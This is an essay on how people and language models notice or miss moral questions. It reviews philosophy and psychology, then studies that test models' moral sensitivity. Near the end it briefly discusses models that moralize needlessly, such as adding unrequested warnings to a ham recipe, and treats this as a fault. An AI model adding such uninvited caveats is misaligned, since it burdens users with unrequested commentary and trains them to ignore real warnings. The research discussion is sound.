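When the two sides know the facts, have stopped arguing over the word "moral" and understand how the other sees the case, only moral argument is left. It is slow but need not be hopeless. Beth could ask Anna what she would think of a woman who meant to have her baby and drank heavily throughout the pregnancy. Anna would probably say that a friend could criticize the woman. Then something besides the woman's own life can matter during a pregnancy, and Beth will ask why it stops mattering when the woman decides to end the pregnancy. Anna can answer that the drinker's child will be born and live with the damage, whereas after an abortion no child exists to suffer. Beth will have to say whether she thinks an embryo loses anything by not being born. The sisters are now discussing what an embryo's future is worth, and Anna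 has given a moral reason for her view that abortion is not a moral matter.

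## How a moral question is noticed or missed

Beth and Anna could argue all evening because each had a view about abortion. Jane can likewise dispute Tom's reason for rejecting her question. Nora has given no reason, so Jane can only ask her the question, and once she does, Nora is no longer unaware of it.

Nora's silence also differs from the gap in the library rules, which did not cover photographs. She may sincerely believe that it is wrong to cause needless suffering. If farmers cause pigs to suffer needlessly, her principle already counts against buying pork, but she has never applied it there.

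### Rules that come before principles

In *Moral Literacy*, Herman (1997) describes a "basic, learned capacity to acquire and use moral knowledge" and compares it to being able to read. Knowing facts is not enough for literacy. A person who can name and date the great operas of the nineteenth century but cannot hear the difference between Mozart and Verdi is not musically literate. Similarly, someone could recite a code of conduct but not notice that a colleague is humiliating a trainee.

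In earlier work, Herman used a related idea to address a problem in Kant's ethics. Kant's categorical imperative tells us, roughly, to act only on a maxim (the principle behind a person's own action) that we could will everyone to follow. Critics object that people can only test a maxim they have already formulated, as Vaccarino Bremner explains in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment* (2022). Elizabeth Anscombe gave the example of a man who poisons a group of Nazis through their water supply. He can truthfully say that he is moving his arm, operating a pump, replenishing the water supply or poisoning the people who drink from it. If he starts from one of the first three descriptions, he can apply Kant's test correctly and never consider the poison.

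Herman's answer is that moral training gives people "rules of moral salience", which pick out the features of a situation that need moral judgement. Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, sets out the process step by step. For a man filling in a loan application, it would go like this:

1. He has learned to look out for lies, so he notices that the income he is about to write down is false.
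2. He forms a maxim that mentions this, "I will lie about my income to get a loan."
3. He asks whether everyone could act on that maxim.
4. He judges the act by the result.

The rule he uses at the first step marks a lie as needing examination but doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Without the rule, he might state his maxim as "I will fill in this form to get a loan", find no fault with it and sign. Nora does much the same when she decides to buy the cheapest sausages in the shop. If Jane is right, being more careful at the third step won't help Nora.

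Tsu doubts that rules can pick out what matters morally, because almost anything can matter in the right setting. Yellow shoelaces matter if a man has promised his girlfriend that he will wear them on a date, and no finite list of rules is likely to mention them. Herman could reply that a rule about promises covers whatever the man promised. Tsu answers that a man who takes promises seriously may still forget the shoelaces after a long day, then put them on at once when his girlfriend reminds him. This hardly refutes Herman, since people who know the rules of spelling also make slips when tired, but it does show that a person can have the right rule and still miss what it covers.

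Tsu finds it far-fetched that anyone could be seriously committed to such a rule and never see where it applies. Nora's case suggests that it is not so strange. She would be horrified by a neighbour who starved his dog, so her concern about suffering is real, but she doesn't connect it with her dinner. Brewer (2001), in *Rethinking our Maxims*, accepts the view of some Kantians that virtue requires ingrained patterns of awareness, and Nora's leave out farm animals.

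Since people learn the rules of salience from those around them, a bad upbringing can teach bad ones. A girl in a slave-owning family might learn to notice a rude word to a guest but not the scars on a servant's back. Herman looks for a firmer basis for the rules in Kant's idea that we are all conscious of the moral law. Vaccarino Bremner objects that Kant's argument in that passage leads directly to the categorical imperative, the very test that the rules are supposed to supplement. She proposes that people can form new maxims, or revise old ones, when they meet a case that their existing principles don't fit. The girl may one day notice that the cook grieves for a lost son just as her own mother did, and she could begin to form a rule that this matters, even though she had no such rule before.

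### Rest's four components

The psychologist James Rest divided moral behaviour into four components, the first of which is noticing that a situation raises a moral question. Suppose a payroll clerk comes across a blank where a cleaner's overtime should be. She needs moral sensitivity to see that the cleaner will go unpaid for those hours, and moral judgement to work out what she ought to do. She needs moral motivation to care about doing it more than about leaving on time, and moral character to persist when her manager tells her to drop it. If she doesn't realise that the blank affects someone's pay, she has no reason to use the other three components.

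*Mistakes We Make* (2002), a dissertation on moral perception, similarly separates recognition, deliberation and decision. It attributes accurate recognition to moral principles, moral concepts and skill in grasping the context. The clerk could believe that employers should pay for all the hours people work, and know what exploitation is, but still miss the problem because she doesn't know that the cleaners work nights.

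Psychologists have studied judgement far more than the other components. Yet Blasi in 1980, and Thoma, Rest and Davison in 1991, estimated that it explains only about 10 to 15% of the variation in moral behaviour. Noticing could explain much of the rest, but so could motivation, character and circumstances, so these estimates do not show how much noticing contributes.

The components are also harder to separate than the list suggests. The Kantian philosopher Onora O'Neill treats noticing as a preliminary step, after which a teacher who has noticed bullying still has to decide whether to step in. Vaccarino Bremner replies that a teacher who sees "bullying" where a colleague sees "teasing" already has a good idea of what to do. As in Murdoch's example of the mother-in-law, much of the moral task is finding the right description.

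### What makes an issue easy to notice

In 1991, the management scholar Thomas Jones proposed that some issues are easier to recognize as moral than others because of the issues themselves. He listed six characteristics, which together he called moral intensity:

- how much harm or benefit is at stake;
- how far people agree that the act is wrong or right;
- how likely the effects are;
- how soon they will come;
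- how close the agent feels to those affected;
- how far the effects fall on a few people, not thinly on many.

This account would explain why Nora has missed the question about meat. Pigs may suffer severely, but they do so in sheds she never visits, one shopper's purchases make little obvious difference to them, and hardly anyone tells her that buying meat is wrong.

In *Moral Intensity*, Kusyk and Schwartz (2025) reviewed 125 empirical papers on Jones's idea and found mixed support. They looked for links between each characteristic and the four stages of awareness, judgement, intention and behaviour. Only social agreement and the size of the consequences were consistently and positively associated with these stages. The links were moderate for likelihood, timing and concentration, and weak for closeness. The fact that Nora never visits the sheds may therefore matter less than the fact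 that nobody around her objects.

If social agreement helps people notice moral issues, the wrongs that a whole society accepts will be the hardest to notice. People who rely on others' disapproval to notice wrongs may be good at spotting theft and bribery but still miss practices that later generations will condemn.

### How a question fades

So far, Nora has missed the question because nobody taught her to look. People can also lose sight of a question they are able to see. Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), in *Ethical Fading*, argue that people do this by deceiving themselves, so that the ethical aspects of a decision "fade" into the background. They identify four things that make this self-deception easier: euphemisms, gradual change, mistakes about what caused a harm, and the limits of one's own point of view.

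All four could affect the payroll manager. He calls unpaid overtime "flexibility". He first rounded shifts down by five minutes, then ten, then thirty, and no single step seemed important. When a cleaner complains, he blames the software. He knows how hard he works to stay within the budget, but has only a vague idea of how the cleaner pays her rent. Tenbrunsel and Messick expect ethics training to do little good if it ignores self-deception. The manager might agree with everything in a course on fair pay and still go back to rounding down shifts.

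The same person can also notice a moral question at one time and miss it at another. In a University of Notre Dame news release, Tenbrunsel says that people expect to behave ethically, fail to do so, and then believe that they did. An excellent answer from the manager in a seminar on Monday would be a poor guide to what he notices on Friday, when the accounts are due.

*Stumbling Into Bad Behavior*, a New York Times article by Bazerman and Tenbrunsel, describes an experiment in which participants had to decide whether to keep to an agreement. The experimenters told some of them that they would face a modest financial penalty for breaking it, and told the others that there was no penalty. The participants who faced the penalty cheated more, although an economist would expect it to discourage cheating. According to the article, those who might have to pay saw a financial decision, while those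 with no penalty saw an ethical dilemma.

This is good evidence that a small penalty can backfire, but weaker evidence that anyone failed to notice a moral question. A driver may treat a parking fine as the price of a convenient space because, like Nora, he has never considered that he might be blocking somebody in. Or, like Eric, he may have considered it and concluded that paying the fine makes up for it. Both drivers get a ticket, so the ticket doesn't show whether a driver noticed the question. Asking participants in a study whether it occurred to them that cheating was wrong would put the idea into their heads. It would be better to ask first what they had been thinking about, and count how many mentioned the other parties to the agreement.

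Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019), in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations*, apply the idea to bargaining, where they think people sometimes behave unethically without intending to. A man who lies about the lowest price he will accept for his house may be thinking only about the price. He may not think of the defence that negotiation is a game with its own rules until the buyer accuses him.

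### Better noticing or better judgement

An example with invented numbers shows how failing to notice moral questions can matter more than misjudging them. Suppose a reasoner faces 100 decisions that call for a moral objection. It notices 60 and judges 95% of those correctly, so it makes 57 of the 100 objections. Perfect judgement would add only 3. If its judgement stayed the same but it noticed 90 of the 100, it would make about 86.

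Noticing matters more here mainly because the reasoner has 40 points to gain in noticing and only 5 in judgement. Each point of noticing also adds more, 0.95 of an objection compared with 0.6 for a point of accuracy. A reasoner that noticed 95 of the 100 but judged only 60% of those correctly would gain more from better judgement.

A reasoner can also raise a moral question about a decision when there is nothing to object to. Suppose the original reasoner flags 90 of the other 900 decisions as well as its 60. Only 40% of its 150 flags are then sound. The table also assumes that it correctly judges 95% of the harmless decisions it flags.

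| Reasoner | Objectionable decisions flagged | Harmless decisions flagged | Flags that are sound | Correct objections | Mistaken objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 90 | 40% | 57 | 4.5 |
| Perfect judgement | 60 | 90 | 40% | 60 | 0 |
| Better noticing | 90 | 90 | 50% | 85.5 | 4.5 |
| Looser standard for flagging | 90 | 300 | 23% | 85.5 | 15 |

The reasoners in the last two rows catch the same number of wrongs in different ways. The one who has learned what to look for flags more of the decisions that need examining, while the one who has only become more anxious flags more of everything and has to examine 390 decisions to find 90. That takes time, and 15 people will face an objection they do not deserve. The anxious reasoner also needs good judgement more than the original one did, because it has more false alarms to dismiss.

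In the model, noticing is also a single event, which is too simple. In a case from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, causing someone pain is wrong unless it is a lawful punishment, and even then it is wrong if the person was unjustly convicted. A prison officer might notice the pain, remember that it is a lawful punishment and conclude that he is doing nothing wrong. If he has overlooked a letter showing that the prisoner is innocent, reasoning more carefully about punishment will not correct his mistake. Under the model, this would be an error of judgement, though he needed to notice the letter as well as the pain.

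### Acting well without the thought

A locksmith lets a stranger into her flat and never considers keeping a copy of the key. It would be odd to say that he has missed a moral question. He is probably more trustworthy than a locksmith who considers keeping a copy and decides against it. Bernard Williams makes a similar point about love when he complains that a husband has "one thought too many." If good people often act well without thinking of what they do as a moral matter, it may seem a mistake to care so much about whether Nora recognizes a moral question.

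One reply is that an agent has to respond to the features that make an act right or wrong, but need not classify them as moral. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly distinguishes two kinds of moral concern that could motivate a right act. A person has *de dicto* concern for morality if she wants to do the right thing, whatever that is. She has *de re* concern if she cares about the things that in fact make acts right, such as other people's welfare, whether or not she thinks of them as moral.

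Arpaly's example is Ted, who says that he may not be a moral guy because he drinks, gambles and doesn't mind that his brother is gay. But he wants people not to be miserable. When his friend Clarissa is in a crisis, he sees that a drink and a talk would help her, and he buys the drinks, though he believes that drinking is immoral. Ted misclassifies the question but still does the right thing for the right reasons. On Arpaly's reading, Huckleberry Finn also does the right thing for the right reasons when he helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing that he ought to turn him in.

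The two concerns lead to different actions when someone has false moral beliefs. Arpaly imagines that a clever book persuades two good people that morality requires something they had rightly refused to do. Diana, who wants above all to do what is right, starts doing it, while Deirdre still refuses because she cares about the people it would hurt.

Some philosophers would give both women moral credit for the right acts they did before they read the book. Arpaly argues that this is inconsistent. If wanting to do right is enough for credit, a person who acts on that motive but honestly mistakes wrong for right should not be blamed. Moral ignorance would then excuse people just as factual ignorance does. But factual ignorance removes credit as well as blame. A woman who gives a man poison, honestly believing it is a vitamin, is not to blame, and one who gives him a vitamin she believes is poison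 deserves no praise. Ted and Huck would therefore deserve no credit, since they believe they are doing wrong. Anyone who wants to praise them has to give up the idea that wanting to do right is enough for credit.

If Ted and Huck do deserve praise, Nora doesn't need to think "this is a moral question" to act well. But she still needs to notice that pigs suffer, and she has not done that either. Ted can respond to Clarissa's misery because he sees it across the table.

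*One Thought Too Few* (Aboodi 2016) defends the general desire to do what is right, which critics think is less virtuous than a desire to, say, save this drowning baby. Aboodi argues that a person without this general desire is badly placed when she has good reason to be unsure of her basic values and it matters that she resolve the doubt. Suppose Ted cared only about his friends. His concern for them would give him no reason to ask whether strangers matter too, but a desire to do the right thing, whatever it turned out to be, might give him one.

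### Looking for what one has missed

Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, thinks we are probably all in Nora's position about something serious. He argues first from history that almost every past society did terrible things that many of its members sincerely thought right. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves. They could see the progress they had made but not how much remained. Williams sees no reason to think ours is the first generation with nothing left to discover.

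His other argument is that there are many ways to go badly wrong. We may be mistaken about who has moral standing, what harms children, how many people to imprison or how much we owe the poor. Suppose we are 95% confident, on each of 15 independent questions, that we are not making a catastrophic mistake. The chance of avoiding such a mistake on all 15 is 0.95^15, or about 46%, so we are probably making at least one.

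That figure depends heavily on the questions being independent. Williams points out that some of the possible mistakes exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 mistakes excluded each other, the chance of making one would be 15 times 5%, or 75%. But if all our answers depended on one assumption, so that they were either all right or all wrong, the chance would be only 5%. Williams accepts that a general reason to think moral catastrophes impossible, such as the truth of moral non-realism, would defeat the argument. He writes for people who believe in moral truths, and for them a number well above 5% seems reasonable, though it can hardly be calculated exactly.

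People already argue about all 15 questions, but Williams thinks there may also be a catastrophe that "nobody has even raised yet". As an example his readers have probably never considered, he suggests that each human brain might contain two minds, one in each half, with one giving orders to the other. In the worst case, 300 million frustrated slaves would be living unnoticed inside American heads. Most readers will think this very unlikely, and they may be right. Like the reasoner with 390 flags, anyone who searches widely for missed questions will have to examine many that turn out to be false alarms.

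Caution can protect people against some mistakes they have thought of. For example, someone who is unsure whether animals matter can stop eating them. But a country that fights fewer wars to avoid unjust killing may abandon people to a tyrant, and money spent on one risk is not available for another. People also cannot take precautions against a particular wrong they have never thought of. Williams therefore recommends making it easier to discover wrongs of every kind. His example is a society in which a philosopher knows that we should protect conscious beings, a scientist knows that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer knows how to make nets that do not kill them. Fishing will continue to kill dolphins until these people share what they know and somebody tells the fishermen.

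He would accept large sacrifices to speed up such discoveries, including less privacy and less medical care to prolong the lives of the dying. He admits that these measures might themselves be wrongs that a later generation has to put right, which is a strong reason to begin with measures that require smaller sacrifices.

A reasoner could describe the same decision in several ways, as Anscombe did with the man at the pump, and ask who would object to it under each description. It could also examine a random sample of the decisions it didn't flag, since reviewing only the flagged ones would never reveal what it missed. The original reasoner in the model left 850 decisions unflagged, and 40 of them called for an objection, so carefully checking a random 100 would turn up about five.

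Two people can also estimate how many objectionable decisions they have both missed, using a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one of them finds 60 objectionable decisions among the 1,000, the other independently finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second person has found half of the first person's 60. If she is equally good at finding the rest, her 50 are half of the total, so the total is 100. The two lists contain 80 different decisions, so both people have missed about 20.

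The estimate fails if both people have learned to notice the same things. Two people who have eaten meat all their lives without thinking about it, for example, could make nearly identical lists that don't mention pigs. Suppose 45 decisions were on both lists. The second person would seem to have found three quarters of all the decisions, so the total would seem to be about 67. Since the lists now contain 65 different decisions, the pair would conclude that they had missed only about two, when they had really missed 35. They would do better to bring in someone with a different upbringing, or someone affected by the decisions.

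## Tests of whether AI systems notice moral questions

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now give moral advice to many users and carry out a growing range of tasks on their own. A model might give an excellent answer when someone asks whether it is wrong to underpay cleaners, but fail to mention that the cleaners are underpaid when a manager asks it to tidy up the payroll. It would be in Nora's position. Most tests would not reveal this, because they give the model a story written to bring out a moral problem and then ask for a moral judgement, which is like testing Nora by first telling her about pigs.

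### What the writers of test stories do

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, list five ways in which writers make the moral features of a test story stand out:

1. They include only details whose moral importance is unmistakable.
2. They use words such as "steal", "lie" and "save", which show at once what is at stake.
3. They present the story as a dilemma, usually ending with a question that forces a choice.
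4. They leave out details that might catch the eye but don't matter morally, such as the weather or a brand name.
5. They rely on the ordinary assumption that whatever a speaker mentions is relevant.

Such a story would remove most of the difficulty from the payroll clerk's problem. A test might say, "Maria discovers that her company is cheating its cleaners out of overtime. Should she report it or protect her job?" The real clerk has a spreadsheet with 300 rows and one blank cell, and has to notice the problem without anyone calling it cheating.

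In *Position*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) review existing tests of moral reasoning and point out that these cover only the moral features their designers anticipated. If the designers and the model have both learned to overlook pigs, no question will mention pigs, and the model will lose no marks for overlooking them.

### Published stories and noisier ones

Kilov and colleagues tested how much the editing helps in two experiments with six language models, using 12 stories in each. For every story, a model had to list up to five morally relevant features, give them weights that added up to 100, explain why each one mattered, recommend an action, and say what else it would be useful to know. In each experiment, 22 members of the public answered the same questions about three stories each, and the researchers picked the best human answer to each story. Nearly 600 other people were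 then shown the answers in pairs and chose the better one in each pair.

The first experiment used published stories, which might have been in the models' training data. For the second experiment, the researchers took unpublished narratives and had a language model remove morally loaded words and surround the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. A moral philosopher chose the best 12. This time, the researchers also collected answers from professional philosophers.

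The table compares the models' lists of moral features with those from the public. Each percentage is the chance that a judge would prefer the model's list, calculated from the paper's estimates. Percentages appear only where the difference was statistically significant.

| Answers from | Published stories | New, noisier stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Better (58%) | No clear difference |
| o1 | Better (56%) | No clear difference |
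| DeepSeek V3 | Better (54%) | Worse (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Better (53%) | Worse (41%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | Worse (45%) |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Philosophers | Not included | No clear difference |

On the published stories, no model did significantly worse than the public at any of the five tasks. On the new stories, three models did worse at identifying moral features, and two of these also did worse at weighting them. None did significantly worse at giving reasons or drawing a conclusion. This is consistent with noticing being the main difficulty, though each model gave reasons only for the features it had identified.

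The reversal is modest, since even Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list would win about four comparisons in ten. It could also have causes other than the noise. The new stories could not have been in the models' training data, different people supplied the human answers, and most of the judges lived in Britain, whereas most of those in the first experiment lived in North America. Giving the same models one set of stories with and without the noise would have tested its effect more directly. The judges also did not agree closely. In the second experiment, an average of 73% of them preferred the same answer, but choosing at random in groups of that size would produce an average majority of a little over 60%. Because the judges were members of the public, a model might have got no credit for noticing something most people overlook.

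Developers have since replaced all six models, so the results are little guide to how well current ones would do. The method has a more lasting limitation. In one of the new stories, Julian's family is celebrating his grandmother's 80th birthday at a seafood restaurant, and she serves him grilled octopus. Along with details about the candles and silverware, the story includes the fact that he has just finished a book about the intelligence and emotions of octopuses, and it ends with the question of what he should do. Nora would probably see the problem in that story, though she might order the same dish from a menu without thinking about it. The instructions also told the models to expect questions about the "moral aspects" of each story. The experiment therefore tested whether the models could find moral features when they knew there were some, not whether they would look for them unprompted.

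### Sensitivity as stability

In July 2026, several of the same researchers reported more encouraging results from a different method (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*). The team wanted to avoid human judges, who are expensive and increasingly use AI to fill in surveys. They also didn't want another language model to do the marking, since nobody could trust its marks without already knowing that it was morally sensitive.

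They reasoned that if two prompts have the same moral structure, a morally sensitive model should find the same relevant features in both. Their test worked as follows:

1. They had GPT-5.4 write thousands of short stories about moral conflicts, and selected 1,000 that covered a wide range of moral concerns and social settings.
2. They made five noisy versions of each prompt. Three began with an unrelated anecdote, which was unpleasant, neutral or pleasant. One had irrelevant details added to the story, and one followed an unrelated chat between a user and a chatbot.
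3. They asked each model three times for the morally relevant features of each version and merged the three lists.
4. They used a separate program to turn the features into long lists of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
5. They matched each feature from the noisy version with the most similar feature from the original, averaged the similarities, and then did the same in the other direction.

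A score of 1 would mean that every feature had a perfect match. For a baseline, the researchers also compared each model's answers for 500 pairs of unrelated stories and took the average score. A score no higher than this baseline is no evidence that a model found the same features twice. The eight models came out between February and April 2026.

| Model | Average score | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.855 | 0.60 |
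| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.853 | 0.60 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.853 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.850 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.849 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.834 | 0.58 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.824 | 0.64 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.803 | 0.63 |

Each of the eight main models stayed well above its floor with every kind of noise. A much smaller and older model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored near or below the floor in several conditions, so the test can detect failure. But noise significantly changed how many features the main models listed in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise. Kilov and colleagues think this was mostly a change of format, as when a model splits one consideration into two, though they accept that their measure may be too coarse to detect real changes.

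An example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose a model finds four features in the original story and only three of them in the noisy one. Those three match closely, with similarities of 0.9. The missing feature is still compared with the most similar of the three, and that similarity might be 0.6 because all four come from the same story. The average is then (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.825, which is about what GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.1 scored. Comparing the noisy story's features with the original's gives an average of 0.9, because all three have close matches. A model could therefore miss one of the four features, perhaps the most important one, and still score far above the floor.

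A model that consistently overlooked something would do even better. Suppose a model never counts the interests of animals. When asked about Julian's dinner, it lists his grandmother's feelings, the family's expectations and the waste of food. If the researchers add a paragraph about the weather, it lists the same three things and gets a nearly perfect score. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that stability is necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity, and that a model that gave the same generic answer to everything would pass. They recommend occasional checks on the quality of the answers, but somebody would have to judge that quality, which the method was meant to avoid. They also rely on earlier studies, all older than the eight models, to show that models do well on plain stories.

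The method also depends on deciding beforehand which details are irrelevant. Two experts checked a sample of 30 stories and agreed almost completely that the additions didn't matter. But in the paper's printed example, Anika wants to pay an agency to look after her family's elderly relatives, and her job as a nurse is one of the supposedly irrelevant additions. Her family might think the job gives her a special duty to help, and she might think she already does enough caring for other people. A usually irrelevant detail can matter in some settings, as the colour of a man's shoelaces does if he has promised to wear yellow ones. A model that mentioned Anika's job could therefore lose marks for noticing something relevant.

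### Distraction and context

A model that lists the same features every time may still give different verdicts. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put mildly emotional anecdotes, such as a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before questions from three existing tests. Kilov and colleagues later used the same anecdotes. On questions with an obvious answer, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, an unpleasant anecdote lowered Llama-3.2-3B's likelihood of choosing the moral action by more than 30 percentage points on average.

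That figure exaggerates the effect of unpleasantness, because neutral and pleasant anecdotes also made this model choose worse. Compared with a neutral anecdote, an unpleasant one lowered the models' chances of choosing the moral action by at most a little over ten percentage points. Three of the four models were also very small by current standards. The fourth, GPT-4.1, was affected less, and the anecdotes had no significant effect on it in two of the three tests. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help. Letting them reason at length before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it.

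These results are compatible with the stability scores. Shaw and colleagues mostly tested small models and measured their choices, while Kilov and colleagues tested large models, told them to reason at length, and measured the features they listed. A model could notice the injured person every time and still give the injury less weight after reading about a foul smell. In Rest's terms, this would be a failure of moral judgement rather than moral sensitivity.

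Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed details that arguably do matter. In one of their dilemmas, the only way to save some hostages is to kill the leader of the gang holding them. They varied such dilemmas by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with the reader's own family. They tested 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, and nearly all became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that were strict about rules to begin with shifted about as much as the others.

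In a survey of 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas, the answers shifted in the same direction as the models' answers. People's answers shifted most, by about 12 points, when the victims were family, whereas the models' answers on average shifted most when the story spelled out the benefits. Whether a model's answer should shift at all because the victims are "your family" is itself a moral question, and a strict impartialist and a devoted parent would grade the model differently.

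A test that changes morally relevant details can catch a model that is blind to a moral consideration, even when a stability test misses it. If we change Julian's octopus to a plate of mushrooms, a model that counts animals should drop a consideration from its list, while one that ignores them will not change its list. But the designer has to think of octopuses before making this change. Sauter and Schirmer also note that their study doesn't test whether models detect what is morally salient in an unstructured situation. Their models only had to choose between two actions, one of which broke a moral rule.

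### A verdict on everything

A system can also go wrong in the opposite way, by giving a moral verdict on anything a user types. The best-known early example is Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021 to give moral judgements about everyday situations. Shaw and colleagues later tested models on 500 questions from Norm Bank, the collection of judgements associated with Delphi, and allowed only the answers "It's good", "It's acceptable" and "It's wrong". A system limited to these answers has to give a moral verdict even when someone asks whether it is wrong to put the milk in before the tea. "It's acceptable" is the kind of answer Eric gives about meat, but none of the three options would let Tom give his.

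Kilov and colleagues (2025) criticize Delphi for modelling common moral intuitions without showing the competence that moral reasoning requires. They argue that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger. They also cite Albrecht and colleagues (2022), who found that language models could outperform people on collections of ethical questions yet reverse a verdict when somebody reworded the question without changing its moral content. The criticism also applies to judging whether a question is moral, because a system that learns from people's answers to "Is this wrong?" learns from people who had already accepted the question or had no way to reject it.

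More recent models can reply in their own words, but they too may identify moral argument where people don't. In *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) collected over 11,000 short German passages that contain words associated with morality. They count a passage as moralizing only if it appeals to a moral value to support a demand. An example is a passage that attacks a mayor for championing prestige projects while staying silent about child poverty, and says it is time to hold politicians accountable. A report of how researchers collected data on child poverty doesn't count, though it contains some of the same words.

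Five people and five language models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, classified 150 of these passages. The models called 59% of them moralizing. The three people with a year or more of experience on the project averaged 38%, and the two student assistants were at 23% and 24%. One main reason for the models' higher figure was that they reacted to words such as "duty", "responsibility" or "wrong" in passages that only described or quoted somebody.

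How much the models overcounted moralizing passages depends on the standard used. The corpus's own labels, which came from a longer review process, count 73 of the 150 passages as moralizing, or 49%. By that standard, the models were ten points too high and the experienced annotators eleven points too low. Some of the disputed passages were also borderline or cut off from their context. The instructions also made a large difference. On the full test set, Claude 3.5 Haiku classified 39% of passages correctly with a minimal definition of moralizing and about 70% with a detailed one.

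A text can raise a moral question without moralizing. The neutral report on child poverty is about something most people consider a moral matter, and an order for 400 kilos of pork can raise a moral question without containing any moral words. The results suggest that models rely partly on vocabulary. Such a model will react too readily to a history student who asks what "duty" meant to the Victorians, and may miss a moral question raised by a spreadsheet. Becker and colleagues found a similar pattern. When the models wrongly called a passage neutral, the most common cause was a demand they had missed, usually because the writer had only implied it.

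### What silence does not show

Suppose a caterer asks a model to plan a dinner for 200 people, and it suggests roast pork without comment. The model may have treated the pig's suffering as outweighed, as Eric might, or as irrelevant, as Tom does, or it may not have considered the pig at all. The caterer can't tell which from the menu. If she assumes the model considered the matter and found nothing wrong, she may be mistaken. At most, serving the pork has weak permission, since the model did not object to it.

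Asking the model afterwards has the same drawback as asking Nora, because the question supplies the missing consideration. The model will probably give a fluent answer whether or not it had taken the pig into account before. Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, so a reviewer could search that text for any mention of animals. A mention would be fairly good evidence that the model had noticed, but the lack of one would be weaker evidence that it hadn't, because the written reasoning need not include everything that affects the answer.

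The training data may not preserve the difference between the three possibilities. Suppose a company pays people to label thousands of acts "acceptable" or "wrong", and trains a model on the labels. Someone like Tom has to choose "acceptable" or leave the item out, just as people who say "not a moral issue" nearly disappear from a poll that offers only two answers. If he chooses "acceptable", the model learns the same thing from his label as from Eric's. It may then tell users that people disagree about whether eating meat is wrong, without mentioning that many of them don't think it's a moral question.

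A third label, "not a moral issue", would help, but it would group people who have a reason for rejecting the question with people who have never thought about it. The company could also ask for a short reason. People who chose this label might write "Animals don't feel anything" or "it's just food". A scientist could dispute the first, but the second gives little to assess. Collecting reasons would cost more than collecting labels alone, so it may make sense only for questions on which many people choose the third label.

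A reviewer's work is also harder when a model doesn't mention a moral question. Suppose a manager has a model write a policy on working hours, and the model adds that rounding shifts down to the half hour is fair because staff often arrive late. A reviewer can look up how often they arrive late, or point out that the cleaners never do. If the policy gives only the rounding rule, she has no claim to check and will catch the problem only if she thinks of the cleaners herself. She is less likely to think of them if she expects the model to warn her. And since models learn from what people write, the model may well overlook the same things she does, and its second opinion would then add little.

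### When to raise a concern

It doesn't follow that models should comment on everything. A man who asks for a ham recipe and gets a paragraph about pigs has some reason to be annoyed. He has almost certainly heard the argument before, and if he agrees with Tom, the model has taken Jane's side in a dispute he didn't ask it to enter. If this happens often, he will also learn to skip the model's warnings, including any he would have wanted to read.

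The payroll is a better occasion for speaking up because the manager may not have noticed what the rounding does, the people who lose money are not part of the conversation, and a warning would take one sentence. The model could write, "With this formula, someone who works 29 minutes past the half hour will not be paid for them." That gives the manager the relevant fact without judging it or calling the matter moral. It is just as useful to a manager who thinks of unpaid minutes as a legal problem or a mistake in the formula. Anyone who wants models to be useful without preaching could start with remarks like this.

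It is harder to say what a model should do about a possible wrong that hardly anyone has considered. The user probably doesn't know about it, which is a reason to mention it. But most such suggestions will be mistaken, like the suggestion that each of us has a second, enslaved mind in half of the brain, and users would soon leave a model that offered one with every recipe. It would be more sensible for a model to raise neglected questions with people making large decisions, such as those choosing a supermarket's suppliers, than with someone cooking dinner.

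Sauter and Schirmer describe three policies that a developer could adopt for moral dilemmas. A model could decline to answer them, apply fixed rules to all of them, or weigh the circumstances roughly as people do. Each policy takes effect only once the model treats something as a dilemma. A model that is supposed to decline moral questions will still plan the pork dinner if it sees no moral question in the request. Sauter and Schirmer also made one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, more or less responsive to context by adjusting its internal activity, which lowered its scores on tests of general ability by one to three points. The adjustment changed how strongly the model reacted to details it was given, which is different from making it look for them.

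A direct test of noticing would leave morality out of the instructions. Researchers could give a model 100 payroll spreadsheets in which a formula underpays somebody and 100 in which it pays everyone correctly, ask the model only to tidy the layout, and count how often it mentions the pay. If it did so in about 80 of the first hundred and 5 of the second, that would show it had noticed the underpayment, whereas counts of about 80 and 75 would show only that it had learned to comment on payrolls.
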